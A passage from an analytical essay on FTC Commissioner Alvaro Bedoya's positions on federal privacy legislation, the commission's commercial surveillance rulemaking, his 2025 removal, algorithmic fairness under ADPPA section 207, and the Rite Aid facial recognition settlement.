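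Bedoya replied that "we're just asking questions, exactly as Congress has directed us to do." He wrote that at such an early stage "breadth is a feature, not a bug", since the FTC needed a wide range of comments to decide whether to propose anything. He pointed out that in 1975 Congress had explicitly given the agency power to write rules against unfair or deceptive practices, and he promised to follow the procedure "to the letter".

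This is a good defense of asking questions, but it does not settle how far the eventual rules could have gone. On that point, Phillips had the stronger argument. The notice raised the possibility of limiting targeted advertising, for example, but Phillips noted that the FTC had never brought a case alleging that targeted advertising was unfair in itself. Courts might well have doubted that the agency had the power to restrict it by rule. Bedoya himself had told Senator Roy Blunt in late 2021 that he did not believe Congress had clearly intended the FTC to have "broad rulemaking authority over the economy". Both men thought Congress should write the main law, but they disagreed about whether the FTC should do what it could in the meantime.

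### What he agreed to in April 2023

Bedoya went further at the April 2023 hearing, where he agreed that once Congress had enacted the committee's privacy legislation, the FTC would suspend the commercial surveillance proceeding, focus its resources on the new law, and stay within the rulemaking powers that law gave it. Rodgers put the question first to Khan, who said "absolutely", and then asked Slaughter and Bedoya whether they agreed. Both said yes.

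In 2022, Bedoya had promised only to oppose rules that overlapped with the ADPPA, so he could still have supported a rule on a subject the bill left out. Now he agreed to suspend the whole proceeding. The ADPPA had already lapsed, so this commitment covered whatever privacy law the committee managed to get enacted. Phillips and Wilson had resigned and had not been replaced, so every sitting commissioner had made the same commitment. But it applied only after Congress had passed a law, not while Congress was still debating one.

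### What became of the rulemaking

The FTC received thousands of comments on the notice but had not proposed a rule when Bedoya left the agency in 2025. Four days after the notice came out, the lawyers Hutnik, VanDruff and Burstein (2022) wrote in *The FTC's Privacy Rulemaking* that it was unlikely to lead to a rule anytime soon, and mentioned the many hurdles in the Magnuson-Moss process.

In her statement supporting the notice, Slaughter wrote that the worst outcome would be for the FTC never to start and Congress never to pass a law. The FTC did start, but consumers got neither a rule nor a law. This supports Bedoya's view that FTC rules were no substitute for legislation. It also weakens his case for starting in 2022, because the agency spent time on a proceeding that produced no protection, though the comments may still be useful to Congress or a future commission.

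### His removal and the Supreme Court's ruling

On March 18, 2025, President Trump fired Bedoya and Slaughter, the FTC's two remaining Democrats. The FTC Act allows a president to remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump accused neither of these things. Bedoya said the firing was illegal, and both sued. He formally resigned that June, and the trial court dismissed his claim as moot, but Slaughter continued the case.

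On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that Trump could remove her over policy, in a decision by Chief Justice John Roberts, according to ABC13 Houston's *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner* (2026). The court overturned *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which had let Congress protect members of certain independent agencies from being fired at will, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. That case also concerned an FTC commissioner.

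As a nominee, Bedoya promised Wicker that he would help keep the FTC independent and would not base decisions on "White House requests or pressure". He made his statements about what a privacy law should contain when federal law still protected commissioners from being fired for keeping such a promise. He did not address in them what Congress should do now that a president can fire commissioners for that reason.

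The ruling makes it riskier for a privacy law to rely on the FTC alone. A president could not repeal the ADPPA's limits on data collection, but could remove commissioners who enforced them against a favored company or issued guidance the White House disliked. Promises like Bedoya's about future rules would also be less reliable, since a president could replace the people who made them. State attorneys general and private lawsuits become more important as backstops, because the president controls neither. For the same reason, it becomes riskier to displace state laws and leave enforcement mainly to the FTC.

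Some people will see the ruling as an improvement. Phillips had objected to "unelected" commissioners imposing their policy preferences on the public, and voters can at least hold a president responsible for what the FTC does. But enforcement would be more likely to change after each election, which is a problem for consumers and for companies that want stable rules. Congress could reduce the problem by writing more detail into the statute and leaving less to the agency, though Bedoya warned in 2023 that a very specific law soon goes out of date.

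## How did he connect privacy law to algorithmic fairness and AI?

Bedoya thought privacy law should control how companies use people's data as well as what they collect. That includes using the data to decide who gets a job, a home or medical treatment. He used the term "algorithmic fairness" to mean protecting people from wrongful or discriminatory harm by automated systems that make such decisions. As a commissioner, he argued that existing law already covered much of this harm, but he wanted clearer rules.

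### Why privacy covers the use of data

Bedoya set out this argument at an advertising industry conference on September 20, 2022, about six weeks after the FTC issued its commercial surveillance notice. Some critics thought the notice was too broad. He suspected that they saw privacy as a matter of companies taking data without consent, a view he had once shared.

He answered them with the 1890 law review article in which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis introduced the right to privacy into American legal thinking. People mostly remember their complaint about secret photographs of society weddings, which is about how information is collected. But Warren and Brandeis also described a woman who hired a photographer to take her portrait and later saw it in a shop window, on a Christmas card. She sued to stop the sales and won. She had agreed to the photograph, so her complaint was only about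 what the photographer did with it afterwards.

In 1973, a federal advisory committee proposed a Code of Fair Information Practices for government record systems. Under the code, organizations should use information only for the purpose they collected it for, keep it secure and prevent its misuse. People should also be able to see and correct their records, "to assure accuracy and fairness" in decisions about things like their opportunities and benefits. In 1980, the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, endorsed the principles for businesses as well. American laws on credit reports, financial privacy and children's data include many of these principles.

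Bedoya concluded that for fifty years American policy had treated the use of data as seriously as its collection. He therefore thought the FTC should ask about harms such as exam proctoring software failing to recognize Black candidates' faces, or advertisers using social media data to keep housing ads from certain groups. He also mentioned hiring and health care, where companies increasingly rely on systems whose workings outsiders cannot see.

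The history supports his claim that privacy was never only about data collection, but it is weaker support for using privacy law against discrimination. The 1973 code tried to make decisions fairer by letting people correct errors, which helps if a landlord's screening file lists someone else's eviction. If the file is accurate but the software marks down everyone from certain neighborhoods, correcting errors does little, and preventing that requires a rule about the decision itself.

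### What section 207 would have required

Section 207 of the ADPPA, headed "Civil Rights and Algorithms", contained such a rule. The text in *House Report 117-669* barred companies from collecting, using or transferring covered data in a way that discriminated against people seeking goods or services because of their disability, sex, race, color, religion or national origin. A bank could not have used browsing histories to hide its best loans from Black customers, but it could have used data about race to check whether its own software was doing so. The section allowed this kind of self-testing, as well as efforts to diversify a pool of applicants or customers.

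The ban would probably have covered some unintentional discrimination. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, in which a neutral policy harms one group more than others without a good enough justification. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, relying on the Act's ban on practices that "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of a protected trait. Section 207 used almost the same phrase about goods and services.

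The bill would have done less about hiring, one of Bedoya's main examples, because a job is not obviously a good or a service and the bill excluded most employee data.

Section 207 also required large data holders, the biggest companies under the bill, to assess any algorithm they used in a way that posed a "consequential risk of harm". The first assessment was due within two years of enactment, and they had to repeat it annually. Companies had to describe the algorithm's design, purpose, data and outputs, and explain whether it was necessary and proportionate. They also had to say what they were doing to reduce potential harms, including harms to children, unequal access to housing, jobs, health care, insurance and credit, and disparate impact by race, sex or political party registration.

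Separately, developers of any size that knowingly built an algorithm to help make consequential decisions had to evaluate its design and training data before deploying it. Companies had to send both kinds of review to the FTC within 30 days, and to Congress on request, but they could redact trade secrets and did not have to publish even a summary.

Bedoya did not discuss section 207 of the ADPPA in his September 2022 speech, although the House committee had approved the bill two months earlier. He did not include it among the reasons he gave Congress in April 2023 for supporting the bill, or discuss it in his February 2024 interviews on algorithmic fairness or his July 2024 testimony to Congress. His endorsement of the bill suggests that he found section 207 acceptable, but not that he considered it strong enough.

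### The critics and the 2024 bill

Some civil liberties advocates thought the assessments were too weak. In 2022, The Nexus of Privacy's newsletter article *ADPPA's algorithmic impact assessments are too weak to protect civil rights* criticized the latest version of the bill for dropping a requirement for independent auditors and letting companies assess themselves. It pointed to Facebook, which had repeatedly promised to stop discriminatory housing ads after journalists first exposed the problem in 2016, but hadn't fixed it. It also criticized the bill for exempting government contractors and other service providers, and for lacking whistleblower protections and a right to opt out of automated decisions.

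The bill's text supports much of this criticism. A company would have had to describe its efforts to prevent harm, but section 207 did not explicitly require it to measure how often its algorithm made mistakes about different groups. A lender could have filed a long account of its safeguards without reporting how many qualified Black applicants its software had rejected. But the section also banned discrimination, whatever a company's assessment concluded, and individuals could eventually have sued over violations.

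The next major bill, U.S. Congress' *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024), initially went further. Its April 2024 draft kept a section on civil rights and algorithms. Brody, an attorney at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, told a House committee that the draft would let people opt out of algorithms that make consequential decisions about them. It would also have stopped companies from forcing discrimination claims into private arbitration.

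Lawmakers then removed key civil rights provisions, and the bill had stalled by July, according to *Transcript* (Miller, 2024), a record of a Senate hearing on privacy and AI. At that hearing, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said the bill regulated algorithms "under the guise of civil rights" and gave the FTC's unelected commissioners too much power. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued that these rules belonged in a privacy law because discriminatory results often come from earlier choices about data. For example, when women see fewer ads for highly paid jobs, someone has already chosen the data the advertising system uses.

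Kak's argument is a good reason to regulate data and decisions together. But doing so made it harder to win support in Congress, since some members who wanted a national privacy standard opposed new rules on discrimination.

### Discrimination as an unfair practice

Bedoya believed the FTC could act against discrimination without a new law. Critics said section 5 of the FTC Act did not cover discrimination because the section never mentions it. Bedoya replied in September 2022 that section 5 does not mention privacy or data security either. Congress had defined unfairness by the injury a practice causes, not by its subject, so discrimination could be unfair if it met the same test as any other practice.

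A month later, he and the other two Democratic commissioners applied this theory in a settlement with Passport Automotive, a car dealer. The FTC alleged that charging Black and Latino customers more on average was an unfair practice. Both Republicans dissented from that part of the case. The agency made a similar claim against another dealer, Coulter, in August 2024, again over Republican dissents.

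The FTC has since rejected the theory. In August 2026, its two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, approved the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. It rules out disparate-impact claims under any law and all discrimination claims under section 5. The agency will still pursue intentional discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending. According to an accompanying press release, the agency also agreed to relax some compliance obligations from past settlements, including Passport's.

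According to the statement, when Congress bans discrimination, it specifies the setting, the protected groups and often the available defenses. The Fair Housing Act does this for housing, but section 5 specifies none of these. In 2023, a federal trial court in Texas rejected a very similar theory from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose power over unfair practices Congress modeled on the FTC's. No court has ruled on the FTC's version. The statement accuses the former majority of avoiding a ruling, because it left the claim out of a nearly identical case against a dealer that refused to settle.

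It also objects to disparate-impact liability in principle, arguing that it pushes businesses to balance outcomes by race to avoid lawsuits. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* defends such liability as a way to address policies that look neutral but discriminate in effect. This matters a lot for algorithms because a company can train hiring software on its past employees and end up rejecting qualified women without intending to.

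Bedoya was right that the missing word does not settle the question, since Congress wrote section 5 broadly. But his opponents have the stronger argument on disparate impact, because someone has to decide which groups the law protects and what counts as a good reason for a disparity. Section 207 at least specified the protected groups. The dispute therefore strengthens the case for legislation. Bedoya had reached a similar conclusion about data security after the LabMD ruling.

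The reversal has limits. The statement does not bind the public or the agency, and a later commission could withdraw it. Neither the president nor an agency can repeal the disparate-impact rules that Congress wrote into employment law, as American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out.

### The Rite Aid settlement

Bedoya's favorite example of algorithmic unfairness was the case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid that the FTC brought and settled on December 19, 2023. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had secretly scanned the faces of people entering its stores and compared them with pictures staff had uploaded of suspected shoplifters and "persons of interest." When the system found an apparent match, it alerted employees.

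The system produced thousands of false matches. Bedoya described some of the consequences in his July 2024 written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (Bedoya, 2024). Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl who had done nothing wrong, and her mother had to miss work to comfort her. In another store, employees called the police on a Black customer after an alert based on a picture that someone later described as "a white lady with blonde hair". In State of the Net's *Fireside Chat with FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya* (2024), Bedoya said the FTC also alleged that the system disproportionately flagged women and people of color.

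The case settled, and no court tested these allegations. According to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, the FTC said the company had used the technology in hundreds of stores. Chain Store Age reported that Rite Aid called them a "small group of stores" and said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the investigation began.

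The Rite Aid case fits the unfairness test well. A false accusation or a search is a serious injury, customers could not avoid a system they did not know about, and a system that often failed had little benefit to weigh against the harm. None of this depends on the victim's race or sex, so the FTC did not need to show that discrimination was unfair in itself, although bias was an important part of the evidence. The agency's 2026 policy statement does not mention Rite Aid.

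The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and made it delete the biometric data it had collected. If the company later adopted such a system, it would have to:

- test the system before using it and every year afterwards, including for bias by race, ethnicity, sex, gender, age and disability;
- look for the causes of errors in the hardware, the software and the pictures it used;
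- tell customers about the system, tell people when it had used the system on them, and give them a chance to contest the result.

The company had to test for bias in combinations of these traits as well as one at a time. Suppose a system wrongly flags Black women and white men at a rate of 10 in 1,000, but Black men and white women at a rate of only 2 in 1,000. If the four groups are the same size, the error rate is 6 in 1,000 for women, men, Black customers and white customers. Testing by race or sex alone would show no difference, even though the system is five times as likely to wrongly flag a Black woman as a Black man.

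In his statement on the settlement, Bedoya called it a "strong baseline" for an algorithmic fairness program. The settlement is stricter than section 207 in requiring tests for bias and giving individuals a way to challenge a result, but it binds only one company. Bedoya told Hendrix (2024), in *FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya on Algorithmic Fairness, Voice Cloning, and the Future*, that the FTC was speaking "unanimously" to the rest of industry. The FTC approved the case 3 to 0, but all three commissioners were Democrats, so the vote did not show bipartisan agreement.

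In his July 2024 testimony, Bedoya drew lessons mainly for companies. He argued that section 5 already required them to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm when they automate important decisions. He thought conduct like Rite Aid's might be pervasive, and gave the example of a lender that used a model to charge graduates of historically Black colleges more to refinance their student loans. He did not ask Congress for a law on algorithms. In his spoken version, *Opening Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (Bedoya, 2024), he asked only that lawmakers continue to support the FTC's staff and work.

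### How AI was already regulated

Bedoya applied the same reasoning to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he told a conference of privacy professionals that "the reality is AI is regulated" (Duball, 2023, *IAPP GPS 2023*). Section 5 applied to companies that make, sell or use AI, as did civil rights, lending and housing laws. For instance, if a company falsely advertised that a chatbot could give reliable medical advice, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive.

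He also warned companies that the FTC had "historically not responded well" to the argument that a company isn't responsible for a product because the product is a black box. He urged companies that use AI for important eligibility decisions to consider whether they could explain the system and predict its risks.

Bedoya was correct that AI companies have no general exemption from existing law, but calling AI "regulated" can suggest more oversight than he showed. The laws he named forbid certain conduct, and regulators usually enforce them after someone has been hurt. These laws generally do not require a company to show that an AI system is accurate or fair before releasing it.

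### The two gaps he named in 2024

In February 2024, Hendrix asked Bedoya which protections were missing from existing law, and he named two. The first was a baseline privacy law to fill the gaps between the country's sectoral laws, and he called it "a real shame" that the last Congress had not passed one. The second was a set of clear rules for opaque automated systems that make decisions about people's jobs, housing and health care. He wanted rules for systems that set someone's pay or decide whether they can rent an apartment, and was not very concerned about software that misplaces a pair of glasses on an online shopper's face.

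This is consistent with his 2023 speech. The FTC could act when an algorithm caused a serious injury, but Bedoya admitted that it could not cover every harm and that investigations take time. Victims may not know they have anything to report, because employers rarely tell rejected applicants that software made the decision.

The two gaps partly overlap. At the July 2024 Senate hearing that Miller transcribed, Senator Cantwell described a Seattle man whose car insurance went up by 21% after his Chevrolet sent details of his driving to data brokers, who passed them to his insurer. He did not know the car was collecting them. A data rule could have stopped this at the start, because the car did not need to share the information with brokers to work.

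Bedoya told Hendrix about Gary Bent, a physicist at the University of Connecticut who had surgery after his melanoma returned. Bent's surgeon prescribed intensive rehabilitation, but a week later his insurer refused to pay, saying it did not think he could survive the therapy. Senator Richard Blumenthal alleged that the insurer had acted on an algorithm's recommendation.

If the insurer's system had used Bent's shopping records, data minimization could have kept them out. If it had relied on someone else's test results, a right to see and correct his file might have helped. But an insurer needs a patient's diagnosis and treatment plan to decide a claim. If the system had used only those records, all of them accurate, and still wrongly predicted that he would not survive, the insurer would have broken no data rule. Bent would have needed rules about the decision, such as a requirement that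 the insurer test the system's predictions, tell him that the system had influenced the refusal, and have a doctor review his case.

Section 207 would have only partly filled this second gap. It covered health care and insurance, so a large insurer might have had to assess the system each year and send the results to the FTC. But the section gave patients no right to an explanation or an appeal, and its ban would not have applied to a mistake that was equally likely for everyone. Bedoya did not say whether Congress should put decision rules in a privacy law or a separate one. Some House members have since proposed a separate law, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), to protect individual rights in relation to algorithms.

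AI also makes the first gap more serious. The law professor Ryan Calo told the July 2024 hearing that AI makes companies want more personal data and helps them infer intimate facts from ordinary records, such as a pregnancy from changes in someone's shopping. The ADPPA would have covered such inferences. Existing law already sets some limits on training data. At State of the Net, Bedoya said the FTC's settlement over Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, showed that needing to train a machine learning model does not justify breaking privacy law.

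### Everyday algorithms and rogue AI

Bedoya was more worried about these everyday systems than about AI escaping human control. He told State of the Net in February 2024 that the FTC had to keep up with generative AI, but that simpler and "no less consequential" systems were already spreading through decisions about health care, employment and rent. In another speech as a commissioner, made up of 50 questions, he noted that some people worry about rogue AIs sabotaging the energy grid or poisoning the water supply. Auto Remarketing's *50 questions about privacy & AI from FTC’s Bedoya* reported that he asked whether we should worry more about algorithms setting people's energy and water bills.

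He did not dismiss the larger concern, and in the same speech he asked how people could make sure they control technology "and not the other way around". But his examples of harm came from systems already in use, where the FTC also had the power to act. His 2023 and 2024 remarks on AI concerned much less capable systems than today's, so they are not good evidence of how he would rank the two risks now.
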